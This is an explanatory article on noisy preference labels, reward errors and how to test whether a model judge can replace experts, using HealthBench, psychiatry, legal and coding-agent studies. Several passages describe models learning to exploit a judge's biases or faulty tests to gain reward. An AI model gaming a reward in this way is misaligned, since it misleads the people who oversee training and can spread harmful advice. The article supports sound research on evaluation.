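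Gao and colleagues compared three types of noise: random flips, flips that are more likely when two responses are close in quality, and random errors in each response's score. With all three, the better response in every pair was still more likely to win, so the noise weakened preferences but never systematically reversed one. None of the errors depended on a word or style that the model could adopt. They also fixed the training pairs in advance, so the model never received a grade for its own new responses. Egashira and colleagues instead tied the errors to particular words and graded new responses throughout training, so the model could discover what earned high grades.

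In one experiment, Wu reversed every label among the 30% of pairs with the lowest score gaps, and the smaller reward model changed its preference on 40% of the test pairs. Random swaps at the same rate changed only 20%. So the type of error can matter even when the labels are fixed and the model cannot exploit a judge. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the highest gaps changed just 23%, perhaps because the model could still learn the same rules from the remaining labels. Reversed labels are most dangerous when few other labels contradict them, as could easily happen with an uncommon drug.

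In robotics, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, found that synthetic labels could train simulated bodies to stand, walk and run about as well as human labels did, even though the two sets of labels did not agree strongly. Low agreement therefore need not ruin training, but a model judge's disagreements with a pharmacist could still do harm, because the judge's errors often depend on features of the text, such as a friendly tone, that a language model can easily produce.

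### When the training reward misleads

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined naturally occurring errors in SWE-Gym, a collection of software problems in which a model's fix earns a reward if it passes hidden tests. Two AI models audited the tests, and an error counted only if running the code reproduced it. Of 2,001 problems, 55% had a test that rejected correct fixes. One problem asked for a warning message without giving its wording, but the test accepted only one exact sentence.

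The team trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 512 of the original problems and, separately, on 512 audited problems of matched difficulty, with three runs of each. Training on the audited set led to scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two benchmarks of unseen problems. Simply dropping the problems that the model never solved brought no such gain, although 74% of them had a faulty test. The model learns by comparing several attempts at the same problem, so problems it never solved taught it nothing and did almost no harm. The faulty problems that it sometimes solved stayed in the set and continued to distort its training.

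The set without the unsolved problems still produced the highest training reward. In another set, the team added tests that caught about a quarter of the wrong fixes that had been passing. The training reward on the affected problems dropped by 13 points, while performance on unseen problems did not change detectably. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training reward cannot show which labels are better, because it is calculated from those labels. A lenient judge gives the same answers a higher reward than a strict judge does.

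### Harmless and helpful errors

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, some reward errors don't matter and a few help. A wrong score has little effect if the model almost never produces the response. It usually also has little effect if it is below the model's current average score, since training makes such responses less likely anyway.

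An error can help by lowering the score of a mediocre answer that the model already gives often. Suppose a model recommends ibuprofen to the patient on warfarin 50% of the time, says only "ask your doctor" 45% of the time, and gives the full warning 5% of the time. The correct scores are 0, 0.5 and 1, so the model's average score is 0.275. In the simplest version of the theory, the push on each response is its probability multiplied by its score minus the average. The push is 0.45 × 0.225 = 0.10 for "ask your doctor" and 0.05 × 0.725 = 0.04 for the full warning, so the mediocre answer grows faster and may keep the best one rare for a long time. If a judge wrongly scores "ask your doctor" at 0, the average drops to 0.05, the push on that answer becomes slightly negative, and the push on the full warning rises to 0.05.

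The proofs assume a single prompt and exact calculation of each training step. In experiments with real language models, measures of reward-model quality that allowed for harmless errors usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy did, though the link was sometimes weak.

Even in the theory, a high score for a dangerous answer does harm if the model produces that answer. The benefits concern how fast the average reward rises, and the average can rise while a rare, fatal error becomes more common. Whether a labelling error is harmless also depends on the model being trained, because a response that one model never gives may be common in the next model that a company trains on the same labels. The argument covers only labels used for training, not labels used to compare two finished systems.

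### Checking the trained model with expert labels

Someone or something other than the judge that trained a model has to check the result. A team can generate responses to held-out prompts from the model before and after training, then ask experts which response is better and whether either is dangerous, without telling them which version produced which. The responses have to be new, because a judge's accuracy on older pairs is weak evidence of its accuracy on answers the model has since learned to produce.

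Comparing the judge's preferences with the experts' on the same pairs shows whether the model has improved or has only learned to produce answers the judge prefers. If the judge prefers the trained model on 80% of 300 pairs and the experts prefer it on 52%, most of the apparent improvement is only in the judge's labels. The prompts also need to include enough dangerous questions to reveal whether the model has learned a reversed rule about drug interactions.

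One check early in training is not enough, because exploitation can take time to appear. In experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers planted biases in a judge, and models took 68 to 478 steps to start exploiting them. In Zhang and colleagues' runs on the original problems, performance on a separate set of test problems peaked at step 30 of 80 and then declined. A team that saves copies of the model during training and has experts compare them can go back to the last good one. If the team then trains the judge on those expert labels, it will need new labels for the next check.

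## Building an expert reference that deserves trust

A team can measure how often a model judge is wrong by comparing the judge's labels with an expert reference set, a sample of response pairs that experts have labelled. If the experts mislabel a pair, a judge that labels it correctly looks wrong, and one that makes the same mistake looks right. A reference set therefore needs more care than ordinary training labels, where random errors partly cancel out.

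### Asking a question experts can answer

Asking experts "Which response is better?" leaves each of them to decide what "better" means. For the warfarin question, one pharmacist might think mainly about bleeding and another about whether the patient will understand the advice. It is clearer to ask which response would leave the patient safer if they acted on it without asking anyone else. Experts also need a way to say that they cannot judge an item. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) offered physicians this option while testing a prompt meant to make models less overconfident. Of the 90 responses in one set, 21 were excluded because they were cut off or otherwise impossible to judge.

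The experts also need the relevant facts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements from HealthBench, a large test of AI answers to health questions, in which 186 physicians decided whether answers met given criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. In a subset labelled by type of uncertainty, they disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or left out information, but on only 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty.

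Adding a patient's age and other medicines to a question may therefore prevent more disagreement than removing medically difficult questions. Most disagreement will remain, because these categories explained only about 3% of its variation. A reference set should keep some incomplete questions if real patients ask them, since the best response may be to ask for the missing fact.

### Choosing experts and keeping their labels independent

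Experts should judge only work within their specialty, since a medical licence doesn't make a dermatologist a good judge of warfarin advice. A simple way to handle this is to let experts skip tasks outside their expertise, as Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did with lawyers in *JudgmentBench*. Experts should also practise on a few items outside the reference set, so that they discover misunderstandings before their labels count.

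The experts should then label the responses without seeing the judge's labels or each other's. An expert who sees the judge's choice first may be influenced by it, which raises agreement without making the judge any better. The team should also hide which model wrote each response and vary the order in which the responses appear.

The HealthBench figures help to show why one label per item is not enough. Suppose every split came from independent slips, and each physician slipped with the same probability e. Two physicians disagree when exactly one of them slips, so

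2e(1 − e) = 0.225, which gives e ≈ 0.13

A perfect judge would then agree with a single physician on only 87% of cases. A majority of three physicians would be wrong when at least two slipped, with probability 3e²(1 − e) + e³, or about 5%. A second label would reveal many of the slips but could not show which physician was right. In HealthBench, 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders, so most disagreements had no majority. Three labels per item is a sensible minimum, and the team should keep every vote and the reason for it, as well as the final label.

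### Three psychiatrists with three standards

Experts can also disagree for reasons other than slips. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then independently rated 360 AI responses to invented mental-health questions from 1 to 5 on eight factors. Reliability, measured as the share of the variation in ratings that reflected real differences between responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 for a single rater. A common guideline calls anything below 0.40 poor.

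| Factor | Reliability of one psychiatrist | Reliability of the average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

The psychiatrists disagreed most in areas where a wrong label could do especially serious harm. Their ratings deviated by an average of 0.60 points both for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations and for those that risked supporting suicidal thoughts. The average was 0.57 for responses about self-harm and lowest, at 0.46, for those about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

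In interviews, the psychiatrists described different clinical approaches. One looked first for direct harm and was fairly lenient with responses that avoided it. Another worried that a safe but cold response would make someone close the chat and never try again. The strictest emphasised cultural context and wanted the response to say outright that it came from an AI and not a professional. This psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2 for boundaries, including 96% of those that the most lenient psychiatrist gave a 4.

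Three people can't represent psychiatry, and Jafari and colleagues call for replication with other panels. The figures may also be low partly because the responses were similar in quality, which left raters fewer real differences to detect. But the interviews suggest that carelessness doesn't explain the disagreement.

In HealthBench, by contrast, consistent differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in labels. The choice of criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was variation from case to case. Removing the votes of seven unusual graders changed the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. The physicians gave yes-or-no answers about specific criteria, which may leave less room for a personal standard than a five-point scale for empathy.

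No physician graded the same HealthBench case twice, so we can't tell from the data whether a physician was inconsistent or had a firm opinion about a particular case. Inconsistency could be substantial, since Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who read the same borderline breast biopsy twice agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. A labelling team can measure inconsistency by showing each expert a few items again some weeks later.

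### When a majority vote measures the truth

Collecting more votes always makes a panel's average more stable. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Across all factors, a single psychiatrist's reliability was 0.269, so the formula gives 0.525 for the average of three. Reaching 0.75, which the same guideline calls excellent, would take nine psychiatrists, or 32 for boundaries alone. But a stable average can still be wrong, or the question may have no single right answer.

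A majority vote tends to be right when the question has an answer that doesn't depend on who is on the panel, each expert is more likely to be right than wrong, and the experts' mistakes are mostly independent. For example, whether ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in patients taking warfarin doesn't depend on which pharmacists are asked. If three pharmacists are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 97% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes because they learned from the same outdated guideline, their majority is no more accurate than any one of them.

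Whether a response must disclose that it comes from an AI is a different kind of question. A larger panel more reliably identifies the more popular standard, but that standard may still be wrong. If 40% of psychiatrists think disclosure is required, they will be the majority on a random panel of three about 35% of the time, but on a panel of 101 only about 2% of the time. Averaging scores can be even worse, because a 4 and a 2 become a 3 that neither psychiatrist would defend.

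Individual votes help a team tell slips from differences in standards. Slips tend to fall in both directions, whereas a difference in standards tends to make one expert score consistently higher than another. The most lenient psychiatrist, for example, scored a response higher than the strictest in 52% of comparisons and lower in only 15%. The experts' written reasons also help, since "I missed the warfarin" describes a slip and "I would never give this advice without a disclaimer" describes a standard, and the two call for different treatment.

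### Adjudicating the splits

Adjudication is a second review of the items on which experts disagreed. It works well for correcting oversights. For example, a pharmacist who missed the word "warfarin" will usually change their vote when a colleague points it out.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication could have settled the psychiatrists' disagreements. They argue that longer discussion might produce conformity, and that agreement would require someone to abandon a defensible clinical philosophy. Discussion can't prove that one philosophy is correct, but a hospital can decide which standard its own system should meet, and the experts can apply that standard even if they would have chosen another. Whether a response contains a disclaimer is then a matter of fact. If the hospital has no policy, the team can mark the item as contested or keep the split as a soft label, such as 0.67 for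 a two-to-one vote. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their clinical approach before they start, so that later users can see which approach produced which ratings.

The team should write the adjudication rule in advance. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), a study of AI help with knee X-rays, reports that three readers settled their disagreements by discussion without a fixed rule, and some X-rays with identical sets of votes ended up with different grades. One workable rule is to show each expert the others' reasons without names, ask for a second vote, and change the label only if someone has identified an overlooked fact or a relevant policy. If one expert still considers a response seriously harmful, a specialist should review it before it enters the reference set as safe.

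### Finding enough dangerous cases

Afrasyab gave 120 responses to three physicians, and only 6.7% were considered unsafe by at least two physicians. Afrasyab therefore built another set of 72, favouring questions with missing information and prompts that forced the model to commit to an answer. No judge's labels influenced the selection, which is essential because a set made up of responses that the judge flagged can show the judge's false alarms but none of its misses.

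Even so, the physicians, by majority vote, found only six unsafe responses among the 66 they could judge. The AI judge, GPT-5.4-nano, caught all six, but the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate was 61% to 100%. Ruling out a miss rate above about 1% would take 300 unsafe responses.

A team can supplement natural cases with ones it makes itself. For example, a pharmacist can delete the bleeding warning from a good answer or multiply a dose by ten, so that the right label is clear from the start. These errors may be easier to spot than the ones models make by themselves, so the team should report results for the two groups separately. To work out the judge's error rate on ordinary traffic, the team also needs to keep a random sample apart from the enriched one, or record how likely each item was to be selected.

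### When an expert fails as a rater

Qualified people can also submit careless labels. One of Afrasyab's three physicians labelled 5.8% of the 120-response set unsafe, but 87.8% of a 90-response set. Some increase was plausible because the smaller set contained many responses on which two model judges disagreed. But the other two physicians agreed with each other on 97.1% of the items they could judge, and considered all 46 disputed responses safe.

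The physician also gave almost word-for-word the same reasons on 79 of the 90 items and flagged no cut-off responses, while the other two flagged 17 and 19. Afrasyab excluded the submission as unreliable. If one physician had labelled each item instead of three, these labels could have become the reference, and nobody could have compared them with a colleague's.

The missed cut-off responses are stronger evidence for the exclusion than the high rate of unsafe labels, because anyone who read the responses carefully would have noticed they were cut off. The high rate alone would not have justified the exclusion, since the strictest psychiatrist's ratings were also unusual but followed a consistent standard. A team can plant a few cut-off responses, along with some repeats and some pairs with an obvious answer.

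It should also set its exclusion rules before comparing anyone's labels with the judge's, or it may end up removing the experts who disagree with the model. In the 72-response set, one physician again differed noticeably from the other two. Afrasyab found no templated answers there, kept the labels, and reported that leaving them out did not change the main result.

### How the choice of reference changes a result

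Baltay and colleagues had 51 high-school students look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once alone and once with an AI assistant, at least four weeks apart. The assistant raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, measured against the labels from the public collection that supplied the X-rays. A radiologist and two radiology trainees then graded the X-rays without seeing those labels, the assistant's predictions or each other's grades. After discussion, they placed 23 of the 50 in a doubtful grade between healthy and diseased. On the other 27, accuracy was 78.4% without the assistant and 80.8% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

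Most of the change came from leaving out the doubtful X-rays. On the 27 clear ones, the public labels also gave a small gain that was not significant. On the 23 doubtful ones, students switched to the public label 116 times after seeing the assistant's verdict, and away from it 26 times. The assistant had learned from labels in the same collection, so students who followed it got credit for matching that collection's conventions on X-rays that the panel could not classify. When Baltay and colleagues kept all 50 X-rays and counted the doubtful ones as healthy, the benefit almost disappeared. When they counted them as diseased, a small benefit remained, but it was not significant.

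The study shows that the apparent benefit depended on the reference, but it does not settle whether the panel's labels or the public labels were closer to the truth. Before discussion, the panel members' agreement on exact grades was only 0.181, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they graded higher on average than the public collection.

A model judge can gain an advantage in the same way if a company trains it on past labels and then tests it on more labels from the same people. Labels from experts who did not label the training data make a better test. The team should also report the judge's results with and without the contested items.

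### Preferences or written criteria

Experts can compare two responses directly or score each one against a rubric. Yang and colleagues compared the two methods in a study of 51 practising lawyers and 30 realistic legal tasks. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write responses at three quality levels by instructing it to be excellent, good or intermediate in areas such as precision and depth of analysis. For each task, a lawyer either compared the responses in pairs or scored them against a rubric that other legal experts had written.

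The researchers then pooled the judgements on each task and checked whether the combined result ranked the three levels in the intended order. The average rank correlation with that order was 0.908 for preferences and 0.150 for rubric scores. A correlation of 1 means the order matched exactly, and swapping two neighbouring levels gives 0.5. Preferences were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes each, compared with 4.7 minutes for rubric scores.

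Pooling lawyers' judgements makes the difference between preferences and rubric scores look larger than it is for one lawyer. A single preference favoured the response from the higher level 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for rubric scores. Guessing would give 50%. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each is right 67% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right more than 90% of the time.

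The better responses were also usually longer. Yang and colleagues collected 300 further comparisons in which they had reversed which response was longer. Assuming that extra length helps a response as much as brevity hurts it, they estimated that about 66% of the preferences' advantage over chance, or about 11 of the 17 percentage points, was associated with length. The remaining six points are not much more than the four by which rubric scores beat chance, though length may have affected the rubric scores too. Longer legal work can also be better because it covers more, so some of the 11 points may not be bias.

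The study tested whether lawyers could infer the instructions given to a model, not whether they could pick the response that would best serve a client or notice a missed deadline in otherwise excellent work. The rubrics may also have measured qualities other than those the instructions varied.

A preference only ranks one response against another, so in high-stakes work it makes sense to also ask whether each response could cause serious harm. A short list of criteria, such as whether the response mentions bleeding, also makes it easier to see why experts chose as they did. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, instead derived the criteria from preferences. They had at least three experts compare each pair of research reports, then trained a model to write criteria under which the preferred report would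 score higher.

### When the model may be better than the expert

Using experts as the reference assumes that they know more than the judge, which may no longer be true in every field. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 complex published cases, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On 325 emergency cases, it scored 80.3% and the physicians scored 46.8%. The comparison left out the specialists and teams who normally handle such complex cases, as UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes. That article also reports that GPT-5 alone scored 78.9%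 with a short prompt, so most of the ability came from the underlying model.

Judging two answers is a different task from diagnosing a case. A diagnosis has a correct answer, while a judge may have to weigh a missing warning against a needless refusal, or decide how urgently a patient should seek help. A model that excels at naming rare diseases could still prefer an answer because it is longer. Still, the result shows that a generalist's label may be a poor reference when the better answer depends on a difficult diagnosis.

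When experts make mistakes, measuring agreement with them can rank a less accurate judge above a more accurate one. Suppose an expert picks the better response 80% of the time and a judge picks it 95% of the time, with independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 77% of the time. A second judge that makes all the expert's mistakes and no others is right only 80% of the time but agrees with the expert on every pair.

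One remedy is to send the pairs on which the AI judge and the expert disagreed to specialists with more time and fuller records, without telling them which label came from the judge. The specialists should also review a sample of the pairs on which the two agreed, because both may have made the same mistake.

### References based on facts and outcomes

Later evidence can sometimes replace expert opinion. A biopsy may confirm a cancer, and a court record may show when a filing deadline expired. If two responses differ mainly on such a fact, the team can label the pair without a vote. The team should still judge each response by what could be known at the time. A response that guesses the right diagnosis may be worse than one that asks for the test needed to confirm it.

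Outcomes are harder to use because they also depend on luck and on other people's decisions. If one in 100 patients who follow the ibuprofen recommendation has a serious bleed, the advice will look harmless in the other 99 cases. Yang and colleagues reject court results as a measure of a legal brief's quality because a strong brief can lose on bad facts and a weak one can win when the law clearly favours its side. In mental health, the effects of a response may take months or years to appear. Outcomes become more informative over many similar cases, but a team rarely sees what would have happened if the patient had followed the other response.

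Confirmed facts are also available for only some cases. Doctors order biopsies mostly for patients who already look ill, and a bank learns whether a borrower defaults only if it approves the loan. A reference set limited to cases with confirmed facts would leave out untested patients and rejected applicants.

Even a small group of pairs with confirmed answers can also be used to estimate the experts' error rate. The rule for when to ask an expert depends on this rate, and agreement among experts can't reveal it if they make the same mistakes. If pharmacists who don't know the confirmed answers mislabel three of 150 dangerous pairs, their estimated error rate is 2%, the same as in the earlier worked example. If they mislabel 15, it is 10%, and a judge that also mislabels 10% of dangerous pairs is as accurate on those pairs as the pharmacists are.

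## Testing whether the model can take an expert's place

Once a team has a reference set, it can compare the judge's labels with the experts'. Raw agreement, the share of items on which both give the same label, can be very high even when the judge misses half of the dangerous answers.

### Why raw agreement misleads

Suppose an expert and a model judge each mark 1,000 responses as safe or unsafe.

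| | Expert says safe | Expert says unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Judge says safe | 850 | 50 |
| Judge says unsafe | 50 | 50 |

The AI judge and the expert agreed on 900 of 1,000 responses, or 90%. But the expert found 100 responses unsafe, and the judge caught only 50 of them, so its sensitivity (the share of unsafe responses it labels unsafe) is 50%. It correctly labelled 850 of the 900 safe responses, so its specificity (the share of safe responses it labels safe) is 94%.

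Agreement is high mainly because most of the responses are safe. If both raters had picked labels at random, each saying "safe" 90% of the time, they would still have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works with any number of raters, with missing labels, and with scales on which a 4 is closer to a 5 than to a 1:

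alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / chance disagreement

In the example, the raters disagree on 10% of items, and two labels drawn at random from all 2,000 would differ 18% of the time. Alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.18, which is also 0.44.

Two judges can have the same rate of agreement with experts but differ widely in how many unsafe responses they catch. If experts label 100 of 1,000 responses unsafe, a judge that calls every response safe agrees with them 90% of the time, but its sensitivity and kappa are both 0. A judge that catches all 100 unsafe responses but raises 100 false alarms also has 90% agreement, with a sensitivity of 100% and a kappa of 0.62.

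Kappa is less informative for preference labels. If the team shuffles the order of the responses, A and B each win about half the time, so chance agreement is about 50%. Agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of about 0.80, whether the judge's errors are about tone or bleeding. The team therefore also needs to know the judge's sensitivity on dangerous pairs, which is how often it rejects the dangerous response.

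*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026), a paper on a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compared five model judges with physicians on 6,853 HealthBench judgements of whether an answer met a criterion. A judge that always answered "met" would have agreed with the physicians' consensus 85.2% of the time.

| Judge | Agreement with consensus | Share of "met" items matched | Share of "not met" items matched |
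|---|---|---|---|
| Always "met" | 85.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 44.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 84.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 81.9% |

GPT-5 agreed with the physicians least often but recognised the most unmet criteria. Ren chose gpt-oss-120b because it was fairly balanced and its overall rate of "met" verdicts was closest to the physicians'. A team looking for missing safety warnings might reasonably have chosen GPT-5 and accepted its false alarms.

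### The ceiling set by human agreement

Experts don't always agree with each other, so a judge's agreement with experts should be compared with how often one expert agrees with the others. Two HealthBench physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, so a judge that agrees with a randomly chosen physician 77% of the time is about as close to the physicians as they are to each other. If pharmacists agree on 99% of questions about a drug interaction, a judge that agrees with them on 90% is much worse than another pharmacist.

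Human agreement can be low in law. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI systems on German legal cases, cites an exercise by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked 15 beginners' exams. On a scale from 0 to 18, where 4 is a pass, the highest and lowest marks for the same answer were 6.47 points apart on average.

Comparing the judge and each expert with a majority vote that includes that expert gives the expert an unfair advantage. Suppose three experts and a judge are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and err independently. Each expert agrees with the majority of the three 91% of the time, partly because the expert's own vote counts towards it. The judge is just as accurate but agrees with the majority only 88% of the time. Leaving out the expert's own vote removes this advantage.

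Finding no significant difference between the judge and the experts also isn't enough, because a small sample can easily miss a large difference. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) had only 50 HealthBench judgements with votes from three or more physicians, taken from 20 responses. No judge was detectably better or worse than the physicians, but the paper does not treat this as evidence that they were equal. A replacement test should instead be a non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that the judge is worse than an expert by no more than an agreed margin.

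### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed the alt-test, a test of whether a model can take an expert's place, in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It requires at least three people who have labelled many of the same items.

Suppose three pharmacists have labelled 100 pairs. The team leaves out one of them and scores her on each pair by the share of the other two who chose the same response. It scores the judge in the same way. If she and both colleagues chose the warfarin warning and the judge chose the ibuprofen recommendation, she scores 1 and the judge scores 0. If the colleagues split, she and the judge each score 0.5 and the pair is a tie.

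Suppose the judge scores higher on 8 pairs, the pharmacist scores higher on 14, and they tie on 78. The judge is at least as good as the pharmacist on 86% of pairs, and the pharmacist is at least as good as the judge on 92%, a gap of 0.06 in the pharmacist's favour. A t-test checks whether the true gap could plausibly be as large as a margin that allows for the judge's lower cost. With a margin of 0.2, the p-value is about 0.002, so the judge "wins" against this pharmacist even though it did slightly worse. With a margin of 0.1, the p-value is about 0.20 and the judge doesn't win.

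The team repeats this for the other two pharmacists. Each extra test adds another chance of a false win, so Calderon and colleagues apply the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of wins that are false to 5%. With three tests, two wins require the second-smallest p-value to be at most 0.018, compared with 0.05 for a single test. If the p-values are 0.002, 0.012 and 0.20, the judge wins against two of the three pharmacists and passes, because it needs to win against at least half. Calderon and colleagues note that high-stakes fields can set a stricter threshold, such as wins against every expert.

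The verdict depends heavily on the margin. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowd workers, since replacing an expert saves the most money. When they varied the margin for four models, nearly all of them failed on nearly every dataset below 0.05 and passed above 0.3. The suggested values can be too generous for high-stakes work, because the fields where experts are expensive are also those where mistakes are serious. Calderon and colleagues list the consequences of mistakes as one reason to choose a different margin. The team should choose the margin, like the limit on harm, before seeing any results.

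A judge can also pass simply because the labels are lopsided. In one set of summaries, experts gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time, so a judge that always gave the top score would tie on most items and pass. Calderon and colleagues correct for this by giving rare labels more weight. If 90 of 100 responses are safe and 10 are unsafe, each safe one gets a weight of 1.1 and each unsafe one a weight of 10, so the two groups count equally. By their formula, the 100 weighted items are only as informative as about 36 unweighted ones, so the team will need to label more.

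If only one expert is available, such as a pharmacist, another version of the test checks whether the model matches that expert better than a group of non-experts, such as pharmacy students, does. Passing can justify using the model instead of the students, but it doesn't show that the model can replace the pharmacist. The model can also pass simply because the students' labels are poor.

In Nagl and colleagues' study, two of six model judges passed the alt-test on legal answers written by people, but the evidence is thin. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least 30 items per person for the standard test. In Nagl and colleagues' study, three of the five graders reviewed each of 45 answers, an average of 27 answers per grader. Some of those answers came from models, so the average for answers written by people was lower still.

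This requirement is a problem when many people each label a few items. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 people rate 10 pairs each, and reports that the share of wins was uninformative because each person's test had so little data. A hospital could have the same problem if dozens of specialists each spare half an hour.

### The AltRA-Test

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, removed this requirement in a paper from November 2026. The AltRA-Test needs at least three human labels for each item, but they can come from different people on every item, and nobody needs to know who gave which label. It works as follows:

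1. Draw items at random from the reference set until the sample is as large as the set. An item can be drawn more than once.
2. For each drawn item, pick three of its human labels at random. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for these all-human panels.
3. In each panel, replace one randomly chosen human label with the model's label, and calculate alpha again.
4. Subtract the all-human alpha from the mixed alpha, then add a margin of 0.1 × (1 − all-human alpha).
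5. Repeat the procedure several hundred times. The model passes if the 5th percentile of the results is above zero.

The margin is a tenth of the human disagreement, so it is wider for tasks on which people disagree more. On MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between AI responses, human agreement is 0.28, so the margin is 0.1 × (1 − 0.28) = 0.072 and agreement can fall as low as 0.208. When Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced one person in each panel, agreement rose to 0.33. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, it fell to 0.12, below the limit. GPT-5.6 Terra's average of 0.24 was above the limit, but that isn't enough to pass, because the 5th percentile has to be above it too.

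Allowing a drop of 0.072 is more lenient than it looks, because each mixed panel still includes two people, so only two of its three pairs of labels involve the model. If the model uses each label about as often as people do, Omar and colleagues' formulas imply that the drop in the panel's agreement is two-thirds of the difference between two people's agreement and the model's agreement with a person. The model's agreement with a typical person can therefore be as low as 0.172, compared with 0.28 between two people. At that level, the model disagrees with people 15% more often than they disagree with each other. For the HealthBench physicians, that would mean disagreeing on nearly 26% of cases instead of 22.5%.

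### Which models passed

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Some models could not handle every format, so there were 201 model-dataset pairings. With the default prompt, an instruction to reason before answering, the model passed in 71 pairings, or 35%. With the best of up to five prompting methods for each pairing, it passed in 95, or 47%.

The higher figure is probably somewhat too high. The proof that the test rarely passes a bad model assumes the prompt was fixed before the test, and trying five prompts on the same items gives a model five chances to pass by luck. The best single method, a majority vote over three prompts, passed in 83 pairings. A team that wants to try several prompts should compare them on separate items, then test only the best one.

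The task mattered more than the model or the prompt. With the default prompt, every model passed on inferring star ratings from restaurant reviews, but none passed on judging how persuasive an argument was or how lonely a writer felt. Human agreement about loneliness was 0.90, but replacing one person with a model lowered it to 0.61 at best. For a set of image captions rated by experts, human agreement was 0.87 and the margin was only 0.013, so Gemini 3.7 Flash failed even with a mixed agreement of 0.85.

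Results can differ even between questions about the same item. In Calderon and colleagues' older experiments, models passed on questions about the colours of skin lesions but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A model that passes when judging the clarity of medical answers therefore needs a separate test before it labels their safety. None of Omar and colleagues' 20 datasets came from medicine, law or finance, so the pass rates on them don't predict how often a model would pass in those fields.

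Omar and colleagues could check the test itself on one dataset, because its images had known correct labels. They compared 45 combinations of model and prompt with the average person, who was 94% accurate. Eight of the nine combinations at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the other 36 did.

The two tests sometimes give different results. On nine datasets where both could run, their results matched in 68 of 94 cases. For irony detection, nine models passed the AltRA-Test and none passed the alt-test. The team should therefore choose its test and margin in advance.

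### How many items the test needs

About 100 items were often enough. Among models that passed with 300 items, the median number needed was 111. In simulations with four possible labels, 88% of the models that were better than the humans passed the AltRA-Test with 100 items, and 98% passed with 200. Fewer than 5% of the worse models passed, regardless of the number of items.

A plain preference label has only two possible values, which makes the test less sensitive. With these labels, only 82% of the better models passed, even with 200 items. A team that collects plain choices should plan for more than 200 pairs, or ask how strong each preference is. If three oncologists each label 200 pairs, at ten minutes per pair and $500 an hour, the test costs $50,000.

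Choosing carefully which items experts label can reduce the cost of a preliminary check. Unell and colleagues' method, Metric Match, has other models label every item, which is cheap, and measures how well the judge agrees with them. It then draws 20 random subsets and sends experts the one where this agreement is closest to that on the full set. Across 15 datasets, the method needed about a third fewer human labels than random selection to estimate the judge's agreement with humans equally well. On a medical dataset, it saved up to $1,042.

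The method is useful for discarding weak judges early but poorly suited to the final test. It assumes that if a subset of items is typical of the judge's agreement with other models, it is also typical of the judge's agreement with experts. But models that make the same mistakes about drug interactions can agree with one another on every item, including the ones they get wrong. The AltRA-Test's guarantees also depend on the items being sampled at random.

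### When human agreement is low

When the experts barely agree with each other, the model has little to match and the margin is widest. If human agreement is 0.05, the margin is 0.095, so a model could reduce that agreement to zero and still stay within the margin.

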